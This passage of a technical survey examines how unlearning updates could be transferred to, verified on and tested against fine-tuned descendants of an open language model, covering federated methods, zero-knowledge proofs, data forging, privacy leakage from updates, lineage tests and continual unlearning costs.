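Shared training rounds are harder to replace, and FedEraser and NoT both depend on them. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes most methods for deleting a client's data as fast retraining, but descendants have no shared training to speed up. The developer could apply NoT to the base and repair the base with its own retain set. But the resulting update would include a sign flip in the first layer, which later training would undo or work around, and the update would probably be too large to transfer well. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026)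 notes that the usual requirements of federated unlearning are hard to meet even in a network of devices that hold only their current adapters.

Finally, federated methods need clients to take part, and even a federation can't rely on all of them to do so. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) retrains with a few clients that have a lot of task knowledge but little connection to the departing client. It selects them using the training history, which an open release doesn't have.

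| Method | What somebody must store | What the other clients must do | What remains possible for descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | Every client's updates | Train briefly in each replayed round | Correcting a holder's own fine-tuning; untested |
| FUKD | The departing client's updates | Nothing | Only the distillation |
| NoT | Nothing | Train together on retained data | The sign flip, but not the shared repair |
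| pFedUL | Gradient statistics for every client | Retrain their personal parts | The local repair |
| Wu and colleagues | Curvature statistics | Add the correction, then train together once | Adding the correction, without the guarantee |
| HDUS | A separate small model for each client | Stop using one small model | Nothing, unless holders built their models this way |

Federated unlearning supports a fairly modest plan in which the developer computes and publishes one correction, and each holder repairs its own model with its own data. The pFedUL results suggest that a short local repair can recover much of the lost skill. They don't establish that a correction still removes the right information after a copy has diverged, because federated training keeps the copies similar. Nearly all the experiments also use small image classifiers. *FIRM* (2026) addresses language models, but it studies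 a different problem, how to combine forgetting updates from clients who can't share the data to be deleted.

Researchers could adapt Wu and colleagues' experiment to test drift directly. After the shared training ends, each client would train alone for 1, 10 or 100 rounds before the deletion request arrives and every client adds the correction. Researchers would compare these clients with those from a federation retrained without the deleted data, whose clients then train alone for the same number of rounds. Retraining all of those models would be feasible because the classifiers are so small.

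## How can forgetting be checked without handing over the forget set?

Suppose the hospital tells the developer that it has dealt with the woman's records. The developer may want to know both whether the hospital applied the update and whether its model has forgotten her, since the hospital can apply an update correctly and the update may still not work. An honest hospital would also want to know whether its model has forgotten her, and it shouldn't need her records to find out.

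Published descendants are easy to check. If the hobbyist publishes the merged model before and after the update, anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones and see whether the difference is αu. The developer can also download the merged model and question it about the woman on its own computers, so that nobody else sees her records. Checking is harder when the holder keeps its weights private, as the hospital does because they may reveal something about its patients.

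### Proving that the holder applied the update

Two cryptographic tools can help here. The first is a commitment, a short string that the hospital computes from its weights and a random number, then publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the hospital can't later produce different weights that match it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that hidden numbers satisfy a public equation without seeing the numbers. Software breaks the computation into additions and multiplications, then combines their equations into one equation between two polynomials. If the hospital cheats in even one multiplication, the two sides become different polynomials. Different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so testing one random point out of more than 10⁷⁰ will almost certainly expose the cheating.

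In ZK-APEX, the developer publishes a mask of weights to set to zero, and the hospital adjusts its other weights to protect its own skill. Maheri and colleagues designed the procedure so that the hospital can prove it followed these steps:

1. The hospital estimates the curvature matrix C from its own letters, and publishes commitments to C and to its current weights θp.
2. The developer publishes the mask.
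3. The hospital calculates the change δ and the new weights θnew, and publishes a commitment to θnew.
4. The hospital sends a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy three equations.
5. The developer checks the proof against the mask and the three commitments.

The equations are:

θnew = θp + δ

δi = −θp,i for every weight i in the mask

Σj Cij δj = 0 for every weight i outside the mask

The last equation holds only if δ does the least estimated damage to the hospital's skill, so the developer doesn't have to watch the hospital calculate δ. In the earlier two-weight model, the mask and compensation took the weights from (2, 1) to (0, 2.5), so the change is (−2, 1.5). The relevant row of C is (0.48, 0.64), and 0.48 × (−2) + 0.64 × 1.5 = 0, so all three equations hold.

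The developer learns that the committed new weights are the correct result of applying the mask to the committed old ones. It learns nothing else about the weights, the curvature or the letters, although it must know the model's architecture.

The table gives the costs for the image classifier, whose accuracy after this procedure was close to that of its reference descendant.

| Operation to prove | Proving time | Peak memory | Size of proof |
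|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 1.5 hours | 0.5 GB | 391 MB |
| Mask and compensation | 2.0 hours | 0.7 GB | 402 MB |
| One pass of gradient ascent | 4.9 million hours | 245 GB | 58 TB |
| Retraining, then repeating the fine-tuning | 25 million hours | 245 GB | 298 TB |

Maheri and colleagues extrapolated the last two rows from small pieces of the computation, because the whole didn't fit in memory. ZK-APEX takes much less computation because its equations are linear and it requires no training. A developer can also combine many deletion requests into one mask, so each holder needs only one proof per batch.

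Verification takes about ten minutes per holder, so one machine would need about a week to check proofs from 1,000 holders. The classifier is also small, at about 86 million weights. If proving time and proof size grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with eight billion would need about eight days of proving and a 37 GB proof. A holder could divide the work among several machines, though, because each block of weights has its own proof.

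The plain update u should be much easier to verify. Some commitment schemes let anyone add a known number to a committed one without opening the commitment. Maheri and colleagues write one of the checks in their earlier poster in roughly this form, with the new commitment equal to the old one plus the change. If u and α are public, the developer could calculate the commitment to θp + αu itself, and the hospital wouldn't have to prove the sum. The hospital would still have to show that it uses the model in that commitment. Maheri and colleagues didn't test this, because their change δ is private.

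### What such a proof leaves open

The proof starts from a commitment to θp, and Maheri and colleagues assume that this commitment is genuine. Without a separate proof of how it made its model, the hospital could commit to an unrelated model, apply the mask to that, and keep using its real one.

The equations also don't check that the curvature matrix was computed from real data. If the hospital had committed to a matrix with the row (5, 1) instead of (0.48, 0.64), a change of (−2, 10) would pass, since 5 × (−2) + 1 × 10 = 0. A dishonest holder who could pick the matrix after seeing the mask could get almost any change to the remaining weights to pass, including one that restores what the mask removed. ZK-APEX makes this harder by having the holder commit to the matrix before seeing the mask, but that doesn't prove the matrix came from real data.

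A valid proof shows only that the hospital followed the procedure. If the developer chose a poor mask, or the hospital's model has drifted too far for the mask to work, the proof will pass even though the model still retains information about the woman. Maheri and colleagues say this and measure forgetting separately.

The old weights may also survive on a backup drive. Maheri and colleagues leave secure erasure out of scope, noting that it often requires trusted hardware. They instead offer a guarantee about use, which requires every later prediction or update to refer to the committed new weights. A developer could enforce this by demanding a proof with each prediction, but a hospital seems very unlikely to agree to that for every discharge letter.

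### Proofs about the base

The hospital might reasonably ask in return for a proof that the developer unlearned the records, since otherwise the hospital gains nothing by applying u.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system in which a developer proves that each update to its model followed an agreed training or unlearning procedure. The developer keeps one list of short fingerprints for the records in the training data and another for the records it has deleted, and proves with each update that no fingerprint is on both lists. Someone whose record is deleted receives a proof that it is on the deleted list. Because the developer has to repeat these proofs for every later update, it can't quietly put the record back.

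Eisenhofer and colleagues implement full retraining and two approximate methods in this system, although Maheri and colleagues describe it as covering only full retraining. One approximate method subtracts the training steps that the developer originally computed on the deleted record, and the other is gradient ascent. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested all three methods on a linear model trained on 100 examples with ten features each. Proving the original training took about four and a half minutes. Proving the deletion of ten examples took about five minutes with retraining, just over two minutes with subtraction and under one minute with gradient ascent.

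The proof took 24 minutes even for a neural network with only four hidden units, so the method is far from practical for a language model. It also has a gap that matters for leaked files, because the developer gives every record a unique identifier before taking its fingerprint. A second copy of the woman's file under another identifier would have a different fingerprint, a problem Eisenhofer and colleagues leave out of scope.

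### Why the finished weights can't serve as proof

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an expert cannot tell by inspecting a model whether it learned from a given record, because the same weights can result from training with the record or without it. If inspection could reveal this, the cryptography described above would be unnecessary.

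Suppose a model is a single number that estimates an average, and each training step moves it towards the mean of a small batch. The batches (2, 8) and (4, 6) both have a mean of 5, so they produce the same step. If the woman's record is the 8, a dishonest developer can leave the model unchanged and edit its training log to list 4 and 6. Anyone who repeats the step from the log will still get the right weights.

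Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and show that it can also work approximately on real networks. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is about the procedure it used. In their view, this undermines any definition of unlearning based on how close the weights are to those of a retrained model.

Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could get away with forging. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different results, so a verifier has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors and found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance carefully would therefore catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think forging is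 hard. It bounds how much of the space of possible data points could stand in for a given one. The bound scales as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of directions in which changing the data has little effect. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, that factor is 10⁻²⁰.

These results help only when the verifier has a complete training log to check. If a developer has published only the weights, the verifier has nothing to repeat. The bound is also less reassuring for text that people have copied, because a near-duplicate of the woman's file is already a perfect substitute for it.

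In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent forging within a zero-knowledge proof of retraining. Their system chooses each batch with verifiable randomness, so the developer can't pick convenient examples. It also attaches a hidden 0 or 1 to every record, which includes or excludes the record from retraining without revealing which records the developer removed, or how many. Random batches can still contain near-duplicates of a deleted record, so the developer must also prove how similar each example's effect on the model is to the deleted record's, and the system flags examples that are too similar.

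Thudi and colleagues are right that weights can't prove a dishonest developer's account of its training, but comparing models is still useful. If a hospital model recites the woman's file, unlearning has failed, whatever anyone's log contains. The gap between a descendant and its reference also measures how much her records affect the descendant's answers.

### Testing a private model

A test of forgetting needs both the developer's records and the hospital's weights. The ways to run one differ mainly in what each side has to reveal and how the other could cheat.

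| Option | What it discloses | How somebody could cheat | Tested on descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends questions about the records | The holder sees the questions, and the developer sees the answers | The holder answers from another model or blocks those questions | Only by researchers who had both sides' data |
| Paraphrased or invented questions | The general subject, plus any true facts left in a paraphrase | The holder trains the model to fail on similar questions | Not known |
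| Planted markers | Only invented text | Anyone who knows a marker can remove it and leave the real records | In a simulation with distilled students |
| Private computation | Only the final score | Either side enters false data | Not known |
| Trusted auditor | The auditor sees the weights and the records | Either side supplies false data, or colludes with the auditor | Not known |

A commitment can prevent some of this cheating. If the hospital has committed to its weights, it can prove that its answers came from those weights and not from a cleaner model kept for inspections.

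Invented examples can also hide the real ones. The developer could mix one real record with 99 invented records in the same format and ask the hospital for the model's loss on each. If the model has no trace of the real record, its loss should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, and would be the lowest only 1% of the time. With 20 real records, each among 99 invented ones, the average rank should be about 50. An average of 20 would be nearly five standard deviations below that and would strongly suggest that the model retains traces of the real records.

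The result of this test means little unless the invented records are as plausible as the real ones and the real ones rank low in the hospital's model before the update. The hospital also sees each real record in full, even if it isn't told which one is real. If the woman was once its patient, it could look her up, and its own letters about her would also skew the result.

Developers can check forgetting without exposing real patients by planting markers. Before training, the developer adds some invented patients to the data, then includes them in the forget set and asks the holder's model about them. But markers can't be added to a base model that has already been released. Forgetting an invented patient is also only indirect evidence that the model has forgotten a real one. Wang, Wu and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable, since forging can make a model behave as expected while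 the data still influences it. The closest test on copies is the server simulation by Ding and colleagues, which tracked a planted answer through distilled students, though the simulated server was honest.

Private computation would reveal the least. The two sides split every number into random-looking parts, for example 7 into 312 and −305, and give each computer only one part. The computers run the model on these parts and combine only the final result. This is far slower than running the model normally. A curious developer could also enter text about anyone and learn from the score whether that person is a patient at the hospital, so the hospital should insist that the developer commit to the forget set in advance and that the computation return only a pass or a fail.

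If both sides trust an auditor with the forget set and the model's weights, the auditor could run a better test. Agreed software could also run the test in a sealed part of a processor and reveal only the result. But the hospital would still have to prove that it had supplied the right weights.

### Auditing the method instead of the model

An auditor can also test an unlearning method without using the woman's records or the hospital's weights. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeat training and unlearning many times on test data. In each run, they train a model on a randomly chosen half of a set of batches, then unlearn that half. The auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were unlearned and which were never used, skipping the least certain guesses. If the unlearning is perfect, about half the guesses will be right.

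The audit converts any better result into a lower bound on ε, the standard measure for certified unlearning. Under the strictest definition, a method guarantees ε if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after training without the data, or the other way round. An ε of 0.1 allows a difference of about 10%, while an ε of 50 allows a factor of 5 × 10²¹, which offers no practical protection.

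In tests on photographs and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds. Methods without one, including gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set, often had bounds above 50 or 60. These large bounds combine evidence from many batches, so they don't mean that every record is exposed to that degree. The auditor also knew the starting weights and the order of the training data, which most attackers wouldn't. Even so, the gap between the two groups is a good reason to distrust an unlearning method that has passed only a simple membership inference test.

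Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited unlearning on a single model. An auditor could extend their test to descendants by also fine-tuning a copy of the base on unrelated data in each run, then adding u to it. If the auditor guessed well on the updated copies but not on the unlearned base, the transfer would be at fault. The auditor could test the developer's method this way using only public data, before any real deletion request arrived.

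### Does the published update reveal the deleted data?

Publishing the result of a perfect deletion can reveal the deleted record. The earlier model averages the records 2, 4 and 9, so deleting the 9 changes its value from 5 to 3. Anyone who sees both values and knows how many records there were can recover the missing one, because 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9.

A language model is far more complicated, but anyone can still compare how the old and new bases answer the same questions. If the old base gives a particular diagnosis for the woman a probability of 30% and the new one gives it 2%, while answers about other people hardly change, the drop suggests that somebody deleted her records and that they contained this diagnosis. An attacker who had never heard of her could search for such drops across a long list of names.

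Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe earlier attacks that used the difference between the original and unlearned models to identify deleted examples or reconstruct them. Such attacks often require both versions of the model. A company that runs its model privately can withhold the old version, but with an open release, the old version is already public. The developer therefore can't prevent the comparison by keeping u secret, because anyone can compute the same difference once the new base is published.

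It is unclear how much an attacker could recover from a large language model's update. Recovery is probably easier when the update covers one person than when it covers thousands, which favors handling requests in batches. Adding random noise would hide more but somewhat reduce accuracy. A mask reveals less than a full update because it lists positions and not values, but it still depends on the forget set. Maheri and colleagues suggest that the developer add differential privacy, a formal way of limiting what any one record can reveal, when constructing the mask. A forget vector is the riskiest thing to publish, because anyone with its checkpoint can add it back.

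### Unlearning after the records are gone

Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so the developer has to keep the woman's records after she has asked for them to be deleted, possibly for months if it handles requests in batches. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes RELOAD, a method that lets the developer delete the records immediately.

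At the end of the original training, the developer saves the gradient of the loss summed over all the data. When somebody withdraws, it deletes their records and computes the same gradient on the retain set. The difference is the gradient for the forget set:

∇L(forget) = ∇L(all) − ∇L(retain)

In the example with records 2, 4 and 9, the model is at 5 and the gradients are 3, 1 and −4, which add up to zero. The developer saves this sum. After deleting the 9, the developer adds up the remaining gradients, 3 + 1 = 4, and subtracts the result from the saved sum to recover the missing gradient, 0 − 4 = −4. Adding half of this gradient moves the model from 5 to 3, as before.

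One step isn't enough for a neural network, so RELOAD also looks for the weights that hold the most information about the forget set. For each weight it divides the size of the forget-set gradient by the size of the full gradient. It resets the weights with the lowest ratios, on the theory that a small forget-set gradient means the weight already fits those examples well. It then trains the model on retained data.

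When an image classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training photographs, its accuracy on them came within 0.3 percentage points of the retrained model's. The closest of six other methods was 13 points away, even though several of them used the forget set. On TOFU, results depended on how many authors had to be forgotten. With two, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached a forget quality of 0.40 and its utility rose slightly. With 20, forget quality was 0.70, but utility fell by 0.34, a severe loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Newatia and colleagues attribute this loss to the small number of retained examples they could use for repair.

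They argue that the saved gradient is safe to keep because it is difficult to reconstruct examples from a sum over a large dataset, and images recovered from gradients are usually unrecognisable. This is less convincing once the developer has subtracted the retain set's share, because the remainder is the gradient for the deleted records alone. In the example, anyone who knows that the model is at 5 and the missing gradient is −4 can calculate that the deleted record was 9. The developer should therefore protect the saved gradient almost as carefully as the records.

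RELOAD could help the developer produce u for the base, though resetting weights may make the update too large to transfer well. It can't easily run on the hospital's model because, as Newatia and colleagues point out, someone has to recompute the saved gradient after fine-tuning, using the original and new data together. Neither the developer nor the hospital has both. In a test where one party had both, a classifier fine-tuned on a second set of photographs forgot part of the first. Its accuracy on the forgotten photographs was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's, but the divergence between the two models' predictions was 3.45, where zero is a perfect match.

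Deleting the records early also makes forgetting harder to check, because the developer can no longer test the descendants on them. The woman whose records were deleted may still have her medical file. She, or someone she trusts, could compare a published descendant's loss on her real records with its loss on invented ones, without sending the file to the developer or any holder.

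## What would holders have to keep, run and repeat?

Adding u to a model's weights takes about a minute. Most of the hospital's work comes before and after, and depends on files and records the hospital may not have kept.

| Step | What the hospital must have kept | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the base | The exact version, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its file | The hospital may add an update made for another release |
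| 2. Recover the full-precision weights | The 16-bit file, or the base and the adapter | Rounding can erase the update |
| 3. Add the update | A log of earlier updates and merges | The hospital may apply an update twice, or in part |
| 4. Choose α | Test letters, plus a forgetting test from the developer | The hospital has to trust the default of 1 |
| 5. Test the model's own task | Letters it never trained on, and the old scores | Nobody can tell whether the update did damage |
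| 6. Rebuild compressed versions | The compression script, settings and sample text | The laptop version keeps the old weights |
| 7. Replace released copies | A list of everywhere the model went | Old copies stay in use |

A mistake in step 1 may produce no error message. The eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 have weights of the same shapes, so an update made for one can be applied to a descendant of the other, whether or not it works there.

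Even a 16-bit file can lose part of an update. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 is lost to rounding when the hospital saves the result. The average change that Mishra and Mehreen measured was 0.00003. The developer can avoid most of this loss by computing u as the difference between two published 16-bit files, because each entry is then a whole number of steps between neighbouring values, but scaling u by an α below 1 brings the problem back.

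For step 5, the hospital needs to know how much its scores vary by chance. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of fine-tuning open models, gives benchmark averages for runs that differed only in their random seed. The averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. A drop within that range is no larger than a change of seed could cause.

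Step 7 depends on other people. Apertus, an open Swiss language model, offers a precedent for asking them to collect deletions regularly, although its approach filters the model's output instead of changing its weights. Its use policy promises a file of hash values that reflects deletion requests. The policy advises users to download and apply the file every six months, according to *Apertus*, a forum thread that quotes it. But the model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, lists no filter as available yet.

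### Finding the base when the records are missing

Suppose the employee who fine-tuned the hospital's model left without recording which base they used. If they trained an adapter on only some layers, the other layers should still match the base exactly, so the hospital could identify it by comparing files. After a full fine-tune, the hospital could measure how far its model's weights are from each candidate's, and the true base should normally be the closest.

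Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, developed a test that also uses the models' behaviour. It constructs a third model:

θd = θs + θ0 − θp

Here θs denotes the weights the base's own training started from. Since θp = θ0 + Δp, the third model is θs − Δp, which represents what fine-tuning changed. If the hospital's model descends from the base, the knowledge in the hospital's model and the third model should together account for the knowledge in the base.

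Testing a language model involves giving all three models 300 prompts and collecting five answers to each prompt. Small networks, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, turn each model's answers into a vector and combine the descendant's vector with the third model's. The score is the cosine similarity between this combined vector and the base model's vector.

In one family of image classifiers, scores peaked between 0.83 and 0.88 for a model's direct parent, between 0.54 and 0.57 for its grandparent, and between 0.39 and 0.45 for its great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. Shang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 to detect descent and 0.7 to identify a direct parent.

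On Llama 3.1 models from Hugging Face, the test correctly matched 97% of true pairs and wrongly matched 2% of the other pairs. On Qwen 2.5 models, also from Hugging Face, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method that clusters models by their weights correctly matched about 80% of true pairs in both families, but wrongly matched 33% of the other pairs in Llama 3.1 and 21% in Qwen 2.5. Weight distance may therefore not be enough when the candidates are closely related.

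The main obstacle for the hospital is θs, because developers seldom publish the random weights that pretraining started from. Shang and colleagues couldn't get them for Llama 3.1, so they used the pretrained Llama as θs and tested descent from models that other people had fine-tuned from it. The hospital could do the same if it had started from an instruction-tuned release, but not if it had fine-tuned the pretrained base directly.

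The test also becomes less reliable as models change more. Scores fell with every round of fine-tuning, and in one classifier family they stayed above 0.2 but not clearly above the 0.3 threshold. Heavy pruning, which sets many weights to zero, hid the relationship in language models and image generators. To test a distilled student, Shang and colleagues first had to distil it back into the base's design. They recognised 76% of students that were 65% accurate, but only 36% of those that were 49% accurate. The test's failures on students matter less here because u doesn't fit them.

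### Repeating the fine-tuning on a cleaned base

A hospital that still has its letters and training script can fine-tune the cleaned base, θ0 + u, instead of adding u to its old model. If the unlearning on the base was perfect, the result is the reference descendant, apart from random variation.

If the unlearning only suppressed the records, repeating the fine-tuning can be worse than adding the update u, because it can bring the records back. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, later fine-tuning reversed about four fifths of RMU's forgetting. Adding u after fine-tuning avoids this, at least until the hospital trains its model again.

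There is also an intermediate option, which is to add u to the old model and then fine-tune it briefly.

| | Add u | Add u, then fine-tune briefly | Repeat the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the hospital still needs | Test letters | Test letters and some training letters | All its letters |
| Training | None | Short | Full |
| Error if the base's unlearning was perfect | The difference between Δp and Δr | Probably smaller | Random variation only |
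| Risk if the unlearning only suppressed the records | Low until the next training | Some recovery | Some recovery |

Lin and colleagues tested the intermediate option for adding skills. Adding the earliest OLMo checkpoint's mathematics change to their last checkpoint cut its accuracy to 19.6%. Further fine-tuning raised accuracy to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from a transferred change also made training converge faster. The higher score doesn't mean the result would be closer to a reference descendant, which would have trained on the data only once.

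Repeating the fine-tuning faithfully takes more than the letters. In *Tulu 3*, average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 depending on the template used to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The same project found that models trained with two software frameworks performed differently, largely because a common library averaged the loss incorrectly. The hospital should therefore keep its template, software versions, random seed and data order.

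### What it would cost for an eight-billion-parameter model

*Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) describes a fairly small fine-tune of an eight-billion-parameter model, with one pass over 50,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each. That is at most 102 million tokens. The estimate below also assumes that:

- training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the model takes two
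- an H100, a common data-centre processor, performs 400 trillion operations per second in training, and a tenth of that when generating text
- each test uses 2,000 letters of 1,000 tokens

The training then takes 6 × 8 billion × 102 million ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.4 hours of one processor's time. (In practice the hospital would need at least two, because the weights, gradients and optimiser's records don't fit in one processor's memory.)

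| Task | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Add u | Almost none; about a minute to read and write the files |
| Test one value of α | 0.2 |
| Test five values of α | 1.1 |
| Repeat the small fine-tune and test it once | 3.6 |
| Repeat a fine-tune as large as *Tulu 3*'s | 192 |

The last figure comes from a real run, which used 32 processors for six hours. For a small fine-tune, adding u and testing five values of α saves only about two and a half processor-hours compared with repeating the training. A hospital that still has its letters might as well repeat it, unless it suspects that the base's unlearning was only suppression. Adding u makes more sense when the fine-tune was large or the letters are gone.

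### When requests keep coming

After the woman's request, other people will make their own. If the developer computes each update on the result of the previous one, the updates add up neatly:

u1 + u2 + u3 = base after three requests − original base

A hospital that missed the first two updates can add the total at once. But the model moves further from its original weights with each update. Twelve updates of length 1 have a combined length of 12 if they all point the same way, or about 3.5 if they are at right angles to one another.

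*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives an approximate limit on how much the loss on retained concepts can rise:

‖∇L‖D + ½‖H‖D²

D is the distance from the original weights, and ∇L and H are the gradient and curvature of that loss. If the gradient is close to zero, twelve updates in the same direction raise this limit 144 times as much as one does, and twelve at right angles to each other raise it 12 times as much.

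The same study tested the removal of 12 artistic styles or 12 objects from Stable Diffusion models. When the researchers erased the concepts one at a time, each time starting from the previous result, the erased concepts stayed erased, but within a few requests the model was rapidly losing unrelated ones. After 12 requests it no longer produced meaningful images. When they instead went back to the original model for each request and erased all the concepts so far together, the distance hardly grew and the other concepts survived much better.

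More training alone didn't account for the difference. The table shows how many training steps each approach needed to erase the requested styles 99% of the time.

| Concepts erased | One after another, running total | All together from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

After six concepts, both models had taken 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had moved much further. However, starting again for each of the six requests takes a total of 5,600 steps (the sum of the right-hand column).

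Of the general methods tested for limiting drift, merging separately computed updates preserved the most overall. Its weakness is that erasure happened suddenly. As α increased from zero, a classifier kept recognising the unwanted concept in nearly all images until α passed a threshold, after which it recognised the concept in almost none. Averaging several updates can push each one below its threshold. A hospital that lowers α to protect its model's own skill could likewise lose all of the forgetting.

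Language models deteriorate too. The table shows utility on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter Llama whose utility started at 0.60 and which received five requests, each to forget two authors. The figures come from *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, which introduces the COP method. ALKN is an earlier task-vector method designed for repeated requests.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 |
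|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| NPO with COP | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| ALKN | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

After each request, COP stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on the forget set. It then removes the part of any later training step that would change the layer's response along those directions. The developer doesn't need to keep the old forget sets, but each request leaves fewer directions for later updates to use. If every request used the experiment's maximum of 256 directions, a layer with 4,096 inputs would have none left after 16 requests.

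In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied 300 unlearning requests in sequence to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They scored how closely each model matched one that had never trained on the forgotten material, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on both forgotten and retained text after 60 requests. Their method, FIT, scored 0.73 on forgotten text and 0.71 on retained text after all 300. FIT skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, and changes only a quarter of the layers.

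All of this evidence is indirect, because each experiment applied its updates to the same model it computed them on. There seems to be no published test that adds a series of updates to a descendant.

### Handling requests in batches

According to *ICCU* (2026), updating a model for every request is impractical, so developers should collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes unlearning the whole accumulated forget set each time as an option. If each request removed 3% of a model's remaining utility, 20 requests would leave 54%, and the survey reports that real losses per request are often much greater.

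In the Stable Diffusion experiment, handling all six requests in one batch would have taken 2,100 steps, the same as handling them one by one, but with much less drift. The hospital also benefits, because it tests, compresses and releases its model once instead of six times. However, the woman waits longer, and a developer who restarts from the original base each time has to keep everybody's records for the next round.

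A hospital that prefers to fine-tune again after every batch can carry its fine-tuning change forward from one cleaned base to the next. Lin and colleagues did this across their OLMo checkpoints and reached 77.5% on the last, against 75.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. But each round trains on the same letters, so the model may memorise more about the hospital's patients.

If the developer restarts from the original base, each new total replaces the last one. The hospital could keep a copy of its model from before any deletion and add the latest total to that. This stops rounding errors from building up, but the hospital would be storing a model that still contains the woman's records. Alternatively, it can delete the original weights and add the difference between the new total and the old one to its current model.
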